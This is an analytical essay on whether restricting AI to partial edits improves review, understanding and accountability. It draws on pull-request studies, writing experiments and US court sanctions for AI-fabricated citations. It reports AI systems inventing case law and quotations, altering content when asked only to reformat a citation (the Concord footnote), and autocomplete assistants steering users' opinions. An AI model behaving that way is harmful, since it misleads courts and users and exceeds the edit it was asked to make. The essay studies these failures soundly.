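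In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) found that the lengths of a pull request's title and description were more informative about acceptance than most measures of size, while the numbers of lines and files mattered more for review effort. But neither prediction was good. Everything visible when a pull request opened explained 20% of the variation in comments and 12% in time to merge. The acceptance models reached an F1 score of up to 0.958, but a program that always predicts a merge scores 0.957, because projects merge about 92% of these pull requests.

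The relation between size and effort also varies between projects. Dao and colleagues used size alone to predict which pull requests would take the most effort. They measured success by AUC, the chance of ranking a high-effort pull request above a low-effort one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.93 for later pull requests but only 0.65 for projects that the model had not seen. Size may therefore have predicted effort largely by indicating which project or agent a change came from. They also found that some small changes looked safe but then stalled because the agent could not deal with a reviewer's subjective feedback.

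### What pull-request records cannot show

Developers give agents different tasks, and a large task usually needs a large change, so a long review may be due to the task or to the size of the change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that the median size of Claude Code's pull requests was about eight times that of the other groups. Claude Code's pull requests also waited longer for a first review and more often showed signs of poor structure, but the study could not fully separate the effect of size from the effect of the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of five agents drew more comments than human contributors did, while Codex drew fewer than the other agents, possibly because developers gave it simpler tasks.

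Pooling data from different coding agents can reverse a result. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) examined 71,677 pull requests from six agents. One comparison, based on the co-author names attached to the pull requests, showed a gap of −21.8 percentage points with the agents pooled and +23.7 when Codex was excluded.

A merge is also weak evidence that anyone checked the code. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, and some developers merged code without running any automatic checks. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Some of these may have been properly reviewed beforehand, because a developer can go through the code in her conversation with the agent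 and then open the pull request as a formality, leaving no trace of her review in the project's records. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started from a similar suspicion, that merges and rejections do not reliably reflect what an agent can do.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns errors that reviewers missed. Comments and waiting times measure effort, but a quick merge without comments could mean either that the code was correct or that nobody read it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* comes closest to measuring missed errors by counting reverts, where a project later undid a change. The odds of a revert were 0.50 times the baseline for the best agent and 1.31 times for the worst, a larger difference than the one between agents as a group and humans. But projects also revert changes for other reasons, and they don't revert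 errors that nobody has noticed.

These studies support the claim that larger AI changes tend to take more review, but they do not establish that dividing a change into smaller ones would leave fewer errors. An experiment could test that by planting errors in agent-written changes and randomly giving reviewers either the whole change or the same code in parts. An independent audit would count the errors each group missed.

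### A one-line change with a distant effect

The size of a diff is also a poor guide to how much of a program it affects. Suppose a tool-rental shop's software has one function for counting days. A customer who takes a drill on Monday and returns it on Wednesday has had it for three days, but the shop's rental report shows two. A developer asks an AI to fix the report, and the AI changes one line:

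```diff
 def days_between(start, end):
-    return (end - start).days
+    return (end - start).days + 1
```

The report is now correct. But another file uses the same function to calculate late fees, at two dollars a day:

```python
late_fee = 2 * max(0, days_between(due, returned))
```

Customers who return a drill on the day it is due used to pay nothing and now pay two dollars, and late customers pay for one day too many. The diff doesn't show the fee calculation because nobody edited it, and a test of the rental report will still pass.

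The AI could instead have added the 1 in the report's own code. That patch would also change one line, but it would not affect the late fees. A reviewer cannot tell which patch is harmful by its length. She has to know or find out what else depends on the changed line.

This breaks the assumption that search time shrinks with the edit. Suppose the edit still has a 1% chance of containing an error, but the reviewer needs an average of 20 minutes to find it because she has to look through every place that uses the function. The threshold *q*† rises to 20/590, or 3.4%. Since 1% is below the threshold, checking is not worthwhile under the model, and the chance that an error escapes stays at 1%, about twelve times the rate for an edit of the same size that she can judge from its own text. If her code editor lists every use of the function and cuts the average search to 2 minutes, about 2.2 minutes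 of checking becomes worthwhile and the chance of an escaped error falls to 0.34%. For a change like this, a tool that shows what depends on the edited line is more useful than a shorter diff.

Reviewers sometimes look beyond the diff. Farrag analysed 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. In one, on a documentation change, the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched. The true share is probably higher, since Farrag's method caught only about 59% of such references. When reviewers named an outside file, developers later changed it in the same pull request 11.7 times as often as a comparable file in the same folder. Many of these comments suggested code to reuse or a convention to follow, so their number is not a count of errors outside the change.

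Edits to prose can also affect distant parts of a document. If an AI shortens a contract's definition of the notice period from "ten business days" to "ten days", every deadline that relies on the definition comes earlier, but the diff shows only one deleted word. The lawyer who wrote those deadlines has a fair chance of noticing, while a colleague who sees only the diff would have to search the contract for them.

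## What the human author understands and accepts responsibility for

People who favour limiting AI to partial edits expect an author who wrote most of a work herself to understand it better and be more willing to answer for it. Experiments with writers give some support for the greater willingness. There is less evidence for the better understanding, because most studies asked people how they felt about their work without testing whether they could explain it.

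### Taking the blame for polished and drafted text

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares polishing with drafting most directly. In the study, 379 people in the United States each wrote an essay or story of 200 to 250 words. Some wrote alone. Others wrote their own text and sent passages to ChatGPT, which had a hidden instruction to polish them without adding anything new. The rest began with a complete ChatGPT draft, asked for changes, and put together a final version that could include their own writing.

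Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements, each saying that they were willing to take responsibility if critics found a particular fault in the text. The table shows how much each kind of help changed these ratings compared with writing alone. An asterisk marks differences that stayed statistically significant after correcting for testing four statements.

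| Fault that critics might find | Essay, AI polished | Essay, AI drafted | Story, AI polished | Story, AI drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive content | −0.18 | −0.53* | −0.39 | −0.45* |
| Close similarity to someone else's writing | −0.04 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Invasion of privacy | −0.32 | −0.73* | −0.51 | −0.33 |
| Bias or discrimination | −0.26 | −0.60* | −0.35 | −0.17 |

The essay results fit the case for small edits. Averaged over the four questions, polishing lowered willingness by 0.20 points and drafting by 0.55. For stories, though, polishing lowered it more than drafting did, by 0.41 points compared with 0.32. The asterisks mark only differences from writing alone, so they don't show that polishing is harmless. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of around 0.2 points.

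Participants also chose between writing alone for three dollars and writing with one kind of AI help for a sum between $1.50 and $4.50. Li and colleagues randomised the sum and the kind of help, but not who accepted. Someone who takes a pay cut to get a ready-made essay may have cared less about it from the start. The analysis adjusts for pay, demographics, confidence in writing and familiarity with ChatGPT, but these may not capture how much someone cared. Selection could also have affected the stories. Confident story writers would have wanted about 36 cents extra to accept polishing, so those who accepted it were probably not typical.

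On average, participants would give up 85 cents for a draft and 10 cents for polishing. They therefore put a higher price on drafting, which, at least for essays, left them less willing to take the blame.

Li and colleagues identify the model only as ChatGPT, and their paper appeared in May 2024, so the model is more than two years old. The stakes were also low, since nobody expected a real complaint about a practice essay. A court can hold a lawyer responsible whether or not she accepts responsibility, so her willingness to accept it matters mainly if people check a text less carefully when they don't feel responsible for it. The study did not measure how carefully people checked.

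### Ownership and sentence-sized suggestions

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. For the essays in Li and colleagues' study, AI drafting lowered this feeling by 1.32 points out of 5, while AI polishing lowered it by only 0.08. The difference between the two was statistically significant.

Even small suggestions of new text can reduce a writer's sense of ownership. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) had 131 people write three argumentative pieces each: one alone, one with suggestions for the next sentence, and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. The suggestions came from GPT-3 and appeared only on request. On a 20-point scale, sentence suggestions lowered felt ownership by 3.7 points and paragraph suggestions by 5.7. Paragraph suggestions could be five times as long as sentence suggestions,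 so the loss of ownership grew much more slowly than the length of the suggestion.

On a seven-point scale, raters also scored the pieces written with sentence suggestions 0.29 points lower than unaided ones, and the pieces written with paragraph suggestions 0.18 points higher. Dhillon and colleagues think sentence suggestions forced writers to keep switching between composing and judging. A current model would probably suggest better sentences than GPT-3 did, but writers would still have to stop and read them.

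Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an AI editor meant to protect authorship. It suggested one sentence at a time, only when the writer asked, and showed it in grey until the writer accepted it. The 176 participants still felt less ownership of what they wrote with the editor than of what they wrote unaided, by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a 7-point scale. However, the unaided text was an email and the AI-assisted ones were a proposal and a cover letter, so the kind of document may account for part of the drop.

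Half the participants got suggestions that imitated a sample of their earlier writing. They scored about 0.43 points higher on sense of ownership than the other participants, even though AI text made up five percentage points more of their documents.

People can feel more ownership of a text even when AI writes all of it. In Joshi and Vogel (2026), *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, 29 people wrote prompts from which GPT-4.5 generated complete stories. With two of the three interfaces, participants whose prompts were under 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down up to 225 times. Participants wrote longer prompts with these interfaces and felt more ownership of the stories, on a measure that included a question about responsibility. Some of this increase may reflect real authorship, because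 people can decide more of the plot in a longer prompt. In a second experiment, AI suggestions for expanding the prompt led to even longer prompts but no further increase in ownership.

*PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 people a tool that could either draft a reply to someone seeking mental health support or revise a reply they had written. Interviews showed that their sense of ownership depended partly on how much text the AI supplied, but also on whether the message was theirs to begin with and whether they decided how to express it. This is close to Cao's view that the amount of manual work does not determine authorship.

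A feeling of ownership is therefore a weak guide to whether someone can defend a work. A lawyer may feel that a brief is hers because the AI copied her style, yet not know why it relies on one precedent rather than another. Another lawyer might feel little attachment to a brief he could defend line by line. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask people for the reasons behind the work or watch them try to fix it.

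### Copilots, agents and what developers understood

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a tool that helps programmers as they work with one that does the work for them. The researchers recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, which completes code and answers questions in a chat panel, but had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, on tasks of the same type. The researchers deliberately chose problems that existing agents did not solve by themselves.

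Participants solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot. On the tasks they solved, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Total time was about the same once the agent's running time was included.

In the survey, however, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the preference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another complained about ten new files with more than a thousand lines each. A third said that with Copilot, "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand" the changes.

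This is weaker support for partial generation than it looks. Most participants pasted the task description into Copilot's chat panel, as they did with the agent, instead of using Copilot to complete individual lines, and AI wrote most of the code in both conditions. With Copilot they also had to put the code in the right place, set up the software it needed, run it and find the errors. If they did understand the result better, it was probably because of that manual work and not the size of the AI's contribution. Their programs were also wrong three times in four, and understanding a program that doesn't work is of limited use to someone who has to sign off on it.

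### Incremental and one-shot work

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing small pieces with whole tasks, because all its participants used the same agent, the one built into the Cursor editor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in projects the developers had contributed to before.

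Developers who gave the agent the entire issue and asked for a solution succeeded on 38% of issues, while those who divided the issue into steps and moved on only when they were satisfied with the previous one succeeded on 83%. An issue counted as a success if the developer was satisfied enough with the code to submit it, perhaps after further configuration or testing. Nobody independently checked whether the code was correct, so incorrect code submitted by an overconfident developer would have counted as a success.

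The developers chose their own approach, so easy issues may have ended up in one group. One said he trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it through those that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the incremental group had the harder issues, and its real advantage is larger than the measured one. But developers who knew a project well may have been better both at dividing up the work and at finishing it.

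Incremental developers also did more of the work that builds understanding. They read existing code by hand on 15 of 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 for the others. Across both groups, developers succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some of the code and on 5 of the 15 where they wrote none. Writing code may have helped them see what was wrong with the agent's version, but they may also have stepped in mainly when a solution was nearly finished.

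Both studies took place in early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so a one-shot request would probably succeed much more often now. That would remove one practical reason for working in steps, but developers could end up understanding the code even less. Several of these developers learned how the code worked because something broke and they had to find out why, which they wouldn't need to do if an agent got everything right the first time.

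Neither study tested comprehension. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning developers to build the same feature with AI, either in steps or in one request, then taking the AI away and asking them to explain the code and repair a planted fault. The groups would need to end up with equally good code, since otherwise the test would partly measure how confusing the code was. Linux kernel maintainers do something similar informally when they ask a contributor to explain a patch.

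### Autocomplete and the writer's opinions

Even a writer who can defend every sentence may have taken some of the reasons from the AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on what social media does to society. One group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations of their text from a model that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

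In a larger study, participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI assistant's position. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, told Science News that this is "the subtlest of manipulations" and that few people realise it is happening.

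An earlier study of film reviews, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), helps explain why people miss it. Writers whose opinion of a film matched the system's bias did not notice the bias. Others noticed it but treated it as information. One writer with a middling opinion of a film thought the negative suggestions reflected online opinion, was "convinced" by them, and wrote a harsher review than planned.

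*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a likely mechanism in which the interface draws attention to the suggestion, and the writer then develops the suggested idea in her own words. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but if it is right, much of the influence ends up in text the writer typed herself. A provenance record that marked every accepted suggestion would correctly attribute that text to her. She would also sincerely take responsibility for it and could give reasons for it if asked.

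These experiments do not show that small suggestions are worse than long ones. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studied single-word suggestions, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more. It also warns that paid online participants have less reason than ordinary writers to check that a suggestion matches what they mean, so experiments may overstate the effect. Dhillon and colleagues' participants rated the AI's influence on their opinions almost as highly for suggested sentences as for suggested paragraphs (increases of 5.1 and 5.9 points on the 20-point scale), though people are evidently poor judges of such influence.

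The two opinion experiments also used assistants designed to favor one side. *Reactive Writers* draws its strongest implications about such tools, and ordinary autocomplete might lean less, or not at all, on most subjects. A lawyer writing a brief probably runs less risk of changing her mind about the case than of following the first line of argument the tool suggests and never thinking of a better one.

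### Automation complacency over many small suggestions

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less closely because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence points elsewhere. Both are obvious dangers for someone approving a twenty-page AI draft. Small suggestions might avoid them, since the writer has to decide on each one and has usually just been thinking about that part of the text. But if the first fifty suggestions are fine, she has little reason to read the fifty-first carefully. In Lijo's model of checking, underestimating the error rate can cancel the whole benefit of a smaller edit.

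In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants made 300 small decisions under conditions that should have favoured independent judgement. Each time, they first decided whether a group of twelve faces was more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI system's answer and could keep their own or change it.

Participants changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. They didn't obey it blindly, since they kept their answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, but their own judgements became more biased as the experiment went on. Most writing tools offer less protection than this experiment, in which participants answered before seeing the AI's response. Autocomplete supplies an ending before the writer has finished her sentence, so she may never form an ending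 of her own to compare it with.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images for a made-up medical task, with advice from a fictitious AI system. Some of the advice was noticeably wrong, and people went on making the same errors after they stopped receiving it. If the same thing happens in writing or programming, a person's own part of a mixed work may contain mistakes that she learned from the AI's part.

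Kumar and colleagues give a more realistic picture of how developers check an agent's work. The developers watched the agent work for 95% of the responses that changed code, but then examined the diff for only 67% and read the agent's explanation for 31%. A researcher was on the call throughout, which may have made them more careful than usual. The researchers' list of common behaviours includes accepting a suggestion without understanding it and planning to check it later.

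The developers were also warier of larger changes. They stopped the agent early in 39% of responses in which it took more than three actions, and in 9% of the rest. A longer run gives people more time to interrupt, which explains part of the gap, but several said they felt they were losing control when the agent changed a lot at once. That unease is useful because it makes people look at the changes. A series of small changes may never cause it, even if together they rewrite as much of the program.

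Some of the evidence for complacency is unsound. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that some writers went into "auto-pilot", because regular and professional writers made around three more spelling errors with AI help. Their figures, however, compare those writers with people who rarely write, when neither group had help. Overall, AI suggestions made no significant difference to spelling.

Together, these results make it unlikely that accepting AI work in small pieces prevents complacency. None of the experiments compared this with accepting a whole draft, so they don't show which is better. A comparison using planted errors would also have to vary when the errors appear, because people who read the third suggestion may no longer be reading by the two-hundredth.

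## Court sanctions for AI errors in filings lawyers partly wrote

A lawyer who files a brief in a US court is responsible for every citation in it, even if AI wrote only a little of the brief or the words don't feel like her own. In 2025 and 2026, judges dealt with lawyers who had asked an AI to format a footnote, find supporting cases, polish a draft or write an entire brief. Their decisions allow a rough comparison of what happened to lawyers who used AI for part of a filing and those who used it for a whole one.

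### What a signature certifies

In federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that she believes its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law. She must have formed that belief "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty doesn't depend on who wrote the words, so her certification covers a chatbot's paragraph just as it covers a junior colleague's or her own.

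The US District Court for the District of Kansas explains in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026) that good intentions are no defence, because judges apply an objective standard. They consider whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. The lawyer also can't delegate the duty, so she violates the rule if she relies blindly on a colleague who turns out to be wrong. Judges may impose a sanction, such as a fine or a reprimand, only as severe as needed to deter her and others from doing the same.

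State and bankruptcy courts have similar rules. California's section 128.7 uses the same words about a reasonable inquiry, and Bankruptcy Rule 9011 closely follows Rule 11. Some courts now state the duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judges can also punish abuse of the court under their inherent authority, which needs no written rule.

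Courts don't all enforce the duty the same way. A Kansas judge who raises a Rule 11 violation on her own initiative doesn't have to find bad faith, but a New York judge generally does, because the federal appeals court there requires it when the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the filing.

### A citation that Claude reformatted

The smallest AI contribution among these cases was a footnote. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for copyright infringement, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's data scientist, Olivia Chen, submitted a written statement about the margin of error. A lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, used Google to find a journal article that supported her statement.

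*Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025) gives the firm's sworn account of what happened next. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The article was "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces the filed version, which credited Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data".

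Claude was supposed to change only the format, but it also changed the content, as models sometimes do when asked to polish text. The firm's lawyers clicked the citation's link, confirmed that the article supported Chen, and corrected the volume and page numbers. But they missed the incorrect title and authors, along with two other wording errors from the same formatting job.

The publishers' lawyers raised the false citation at a hearing on 13 May 2025. Ten days later, in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination" ("hallucination" is the usual term for material that an AI invents). Because a person had found the real article, she did not think the lawyers had handed their judgement over to the AI. She was more troubled by the check,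 because she couldn't see how a person had compared the citation with the article and overlooked a completely different title.

The judge struck the one paragraph that relied on the article and imposed no fine in that order. She wrote that the error weakened the credibility of Chen's whole statement, and she took that into account when deciding the sample size. Chen had proposed a 25% margin of error, and the publishers wanted 5%. The judge chose about 11.3%, which meant a sample of 5 million records. By the standard formula, Chen's margin would have required about 1 million records and the publishers' about 26 million. Both sides' experts accepted any margin from 10% to 25% as valid, so nobody can tell how much the footnote error increased the sample, if at all.

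### Case law added to a lawyer's draft

The Kansas case concerned patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website. Overstock, the defendant, wanted the court to exclude a technical expert because he had used an incomplete definition of a key term. Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with over thirty years' experience, drafted the response for Lexos, the patent owner. He then asked ChatGPT for case law "as a shortcut". After expanding the facts in a second draft, he asked again, this time telling the model to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour.

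He said he had meant to check the results but didn't, at a time when his mother and aunt were dying. Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems with the citations. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal she had handled. Other cases were real but lacked the quoted words. In one of them, the appeals court had approved excluding an expert's testimony that rested on a wrong definition, but Lexos's brief claimed the opposite.

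Seth told the court that a human had produced approximately 95% of the brief. Robinson didn't accept the figure, and thought it showed that Seth hadn't grasped how serious the error was. The corrected brief was about two pages shorter than the original, which was at least fourteen pages long, so the AI material may have been somewhat more than 5%. But ChatGPT had supplied most of the brief's legal authority. Removing the AI material left only three of the case citations and no authority specific to the dispute.

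A contribution this limited should have been easy to check, since Seth only needed to look up the cases ChatGPT had given him. He could trace eight of the eleven problems to one of his two requests. He did not explain the other three, which by then had been copied into a second brief along with a passage from the first.

Five lawyers had signed both briefs, and Robinson found that all five had violated Rule 11:

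| Lawyer | What he did before filing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Wrote the draft and used ChatGPT | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in that court, duty to report himself to licensing authorities |
| Kenneth Kula | Did not read either brief | $3,000 fine |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Did not read either brief | $3,000 fine, duty to introduce checks at his firm |
| David Cooper, local lawyer | Read both, but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
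| Michael Doell, junior lawyer | Drafted other sections and made minor edits | Public admonishment only |

None of the other four knew that Seth had used ChatGPT. Kula and Joe pointed out that their firm banned AI, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and the firm had no procedure for catching AI-generated material in work he sent them. Cooper had noticed and fixed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft. This time he understandably noticed nothing wrong, because an invented quotation can look as complete as a real one.

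Doell took some of the blame for an error he had little control over, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. His seniors had asked him for small corrections and had not expected him to question a lawyer with thirty years' experience. Robinson considered this in setting the penalty, but not in deciding whether he had broken the rule.

### Briefs that ChatGPT "enhanced"

Amir Mostafavi represented Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent appealing the loss of her employment case. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), he wrote the first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading them. "I looked at the format, not the content," he told a reporter, according to the Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI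 hallucinations*.

Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false. For example, the brief quoted one opinion as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that opinion. A few of the cited cases didn't exist, and many of the real ones had nothing to do with the points they were cited for.

Mostafavi still had his own drafts. If the false quotations were not in them, comparing the drafts with the enhanced brief would have shown every one as an addition. Reading the enhanced brief would at least have shown him quotations he didn't recognise. He had not limited what ChatGPT could change, so he needed to check the whole brief. Evidently, either the other AI tools missed the problem or he did not act on what they found.

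He argued that the errors were "isolated", that most of the citations were accurate, and that the court should let him correct the briefs. The judges disagreed on all three points and added that finding real authority for his arguments was his job, not theirs. They accepted that he was remorseful and had not intended to deceive anyone, and they described the $10,000 fine as conservative. They decided his client's appeal on its merits because nothing suggested that she had known about the errors, and they ruled against her.

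The court refused to make Mostafavi pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had apparently not noticed the false quotations until the judges pointed them out. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to attack a brief's authorities, yet these lawyers had written a full response to arguments supported by 21 fabricated quotations.

### Filings drafted mainly by AI

Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer, defended the Department of Defense in a dispute over which medication its health programme covered. His brief misquoted three appeals court decisions or misdescribed what they held, and cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. After the plaintiff noticed the errors, Renfer said he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft and did not mention AI.

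*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, describes how Renfer's explanation changed at a hearing in March 2026. After Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers put him under oath and began going through the citations one at a time, Renfer said that he had saved another document over his own draft, "panicked", and used AI to catch up. The judge didn't find this credible, because Renfer had filed the brief a week before it was due.

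Judge Numbers sanctioned Renfer under the court's inherent authority instead of Rule 11. The rule requires legal arguments to have a basis in law, and Renfer's did, even though the quotations supporting them were false. Robinson had read the rule more broadly in Kansas, where one of the citations she condemned accompanied a correct statement of law. Numbers found that Renfer had knowingly submitted false material, and would ordinarily have imposed a serious sanction. He settled for a public reprimand because Renfer had lost his job, which had cost him far more than the usual fine.

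In another case, the judges never learned whether AI was involved. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. According to *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (Bush, 2026), the court then asked them who had written each brief, whether anyone had ghostwritten it "in whole or in part", whether they had used generative AI, and how they had checked the citations. It also told them to supply a copy of every authority they had cited, with the quoted passages highlighted.

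Meeting that last demand would have shown whether the citations were real, even if the lawyers had answered none of the others. The lawyers met none of the demands and challenged the order's validity. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay double costs and their opponents' legal fees on appeal, without expressly finding that they had used AI.

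Courts outside the United States have options other than fines. Charlotin's online database of decisions about AI-invented material, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a November 2025 immigration case in the UK's Upper Tribunal, *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. A lawyer had cited one invented case and misrepresented four others. The database lists a referral to the professional regulator and no fine, and records AI use only as "implied". The referral puts the lawyer's fitness to practise in question, which could matter much more to him than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

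### Whether the extent of AI use mattered

Here are the five American cases in order of how much the AI did, with the unknown one last:

| Case | What the AI did | Who noticed the errors | Consequence for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord | Formatted citations | Opposing lawyers | One paragraph struck, no fine in that order |
| Lexos | Supplied case law | Opposing lawyers | Fines of $1,000 to $5,000 for four of five signers |
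| Noland | Rewrote the lawyer's drafts | The court | $10,000 fine |
| Fivehouse | Drafted the brief | The plaintiff | Public reprimand after losing his job |
| Whiting | Unknown | The court | $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs |

The share of the text that AI wrote made no visible difference to liability. Seth's 95%, Mostafavi's "isolated" errors and the genuine citations in the Tennessee briefs all failed as defences, and Bush wrote that citing even one fake case can be sanctionable. Concord is the only one of the five cases in which the judge did not sanction a lawyer personally. The better explanation for this is that somebody at Latham & Watkins had found and read the article. Claude got the citation details wrong, but the article was real and supported the claim. A small AI contribution doesn't explain the outcome by itself, because AI's contribution to Seth's filing was fairly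 small too.

This somewhat supports partial generation, but not keeping the AI's word count low. A formatting error left the human's research intact, but a research error left the affected claims without support, even when it was confined to a few sentences.

The fines don't follow the extent of AI use either. The largest went to lawyers whose use of AI nobody established, while the lawyer whose brief AI had drafted was not fined. The judges repeatedly wrote about how the lawyers behaved afterwards. Judge Numbers contrasted Renfer with a federal public defender who had reported her own AI-invented citations and whom the court simply allowed to file a corrected document. He also cited an appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and thought a lesser sanction would have been likely if she had been more forthcoming. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an Oregon federal court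 went further and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, noting the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse" and evidence that one of the clients had helped to produce the fake citations.

The number of errors also mattered. Robinson gave weight to how many errors Seth's brief contained, and the Sixth Circuit can sanction a whole appeal if most of the argument is frivolous. A lawyer who has AI write less of a filing will probably submit fewer errors, so partial use may indirectly lower the penalty. Five cases from different courts, under different rules, are too few to separate that effect from those of candour, remorse or the judge's temperament.

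These cases also don't reliably show which lawyers used AI for only part of a filing and which used it for the whole. Almost everything the courts knew about who wrote what came from the lawyers, who had reason to play down the AI's part. The California judges accepted Mostafavi's account. Renfer testified that he had written a draft and lost it, which would mean his brief began as human work, but Judge Numbers had only his testimony to go on and disbelieved much of it. A saved draft or a chat log would have been better evidence.

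The extent of AI use could have its greatest effect on whether anyone finds the error. If a reader had an independent 10% chance of noticing each false citation, they would notice a problem in 10% of briefs with one false citation and 89% of briefs with 21. In practice the chances are not independent, because a reader who looks up one case will often look up the others, and one who looks up none will miss all 21, as Noland's opponents apparently did. More false citations probably still make detection more likely, since a single bad footnote in an otherwise sound filing gives the other side very little reason to start looking.

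Even when someone notices an error, the judge may not learn of it promptly. Overstock pointed out Lexos's false citations in a reply brief in the summer of 2025, but Judge Robinson learned of them only months later, when she turned to the motions. Judge Numbers asked what would have happened if nobody had detected Renfer's errors. Some judges lack the time to verify every citation, and some clients can't afford to have a lawyer do it.

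### What databases of caught errors cannot show

The number of known cases has grown quickly. Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 4 June 2026 it held 1,545, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Lawyers may be making more of these errors, but opponents and judges have also learned to look for them, and more people know where to report a case.

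The database includes a filing only if the AI invented something, the signer missed it, somebody else caught it, and a judge wrote about it. It therefore omits signers who compare an AI edit with their own draft and delete a false citation, as well as those whose false citations nobody notices. Social Science Space points out that the catalogued cases are a tiny fraction of American litigation, and that the danger of invented law comes from the cases that go undetected.

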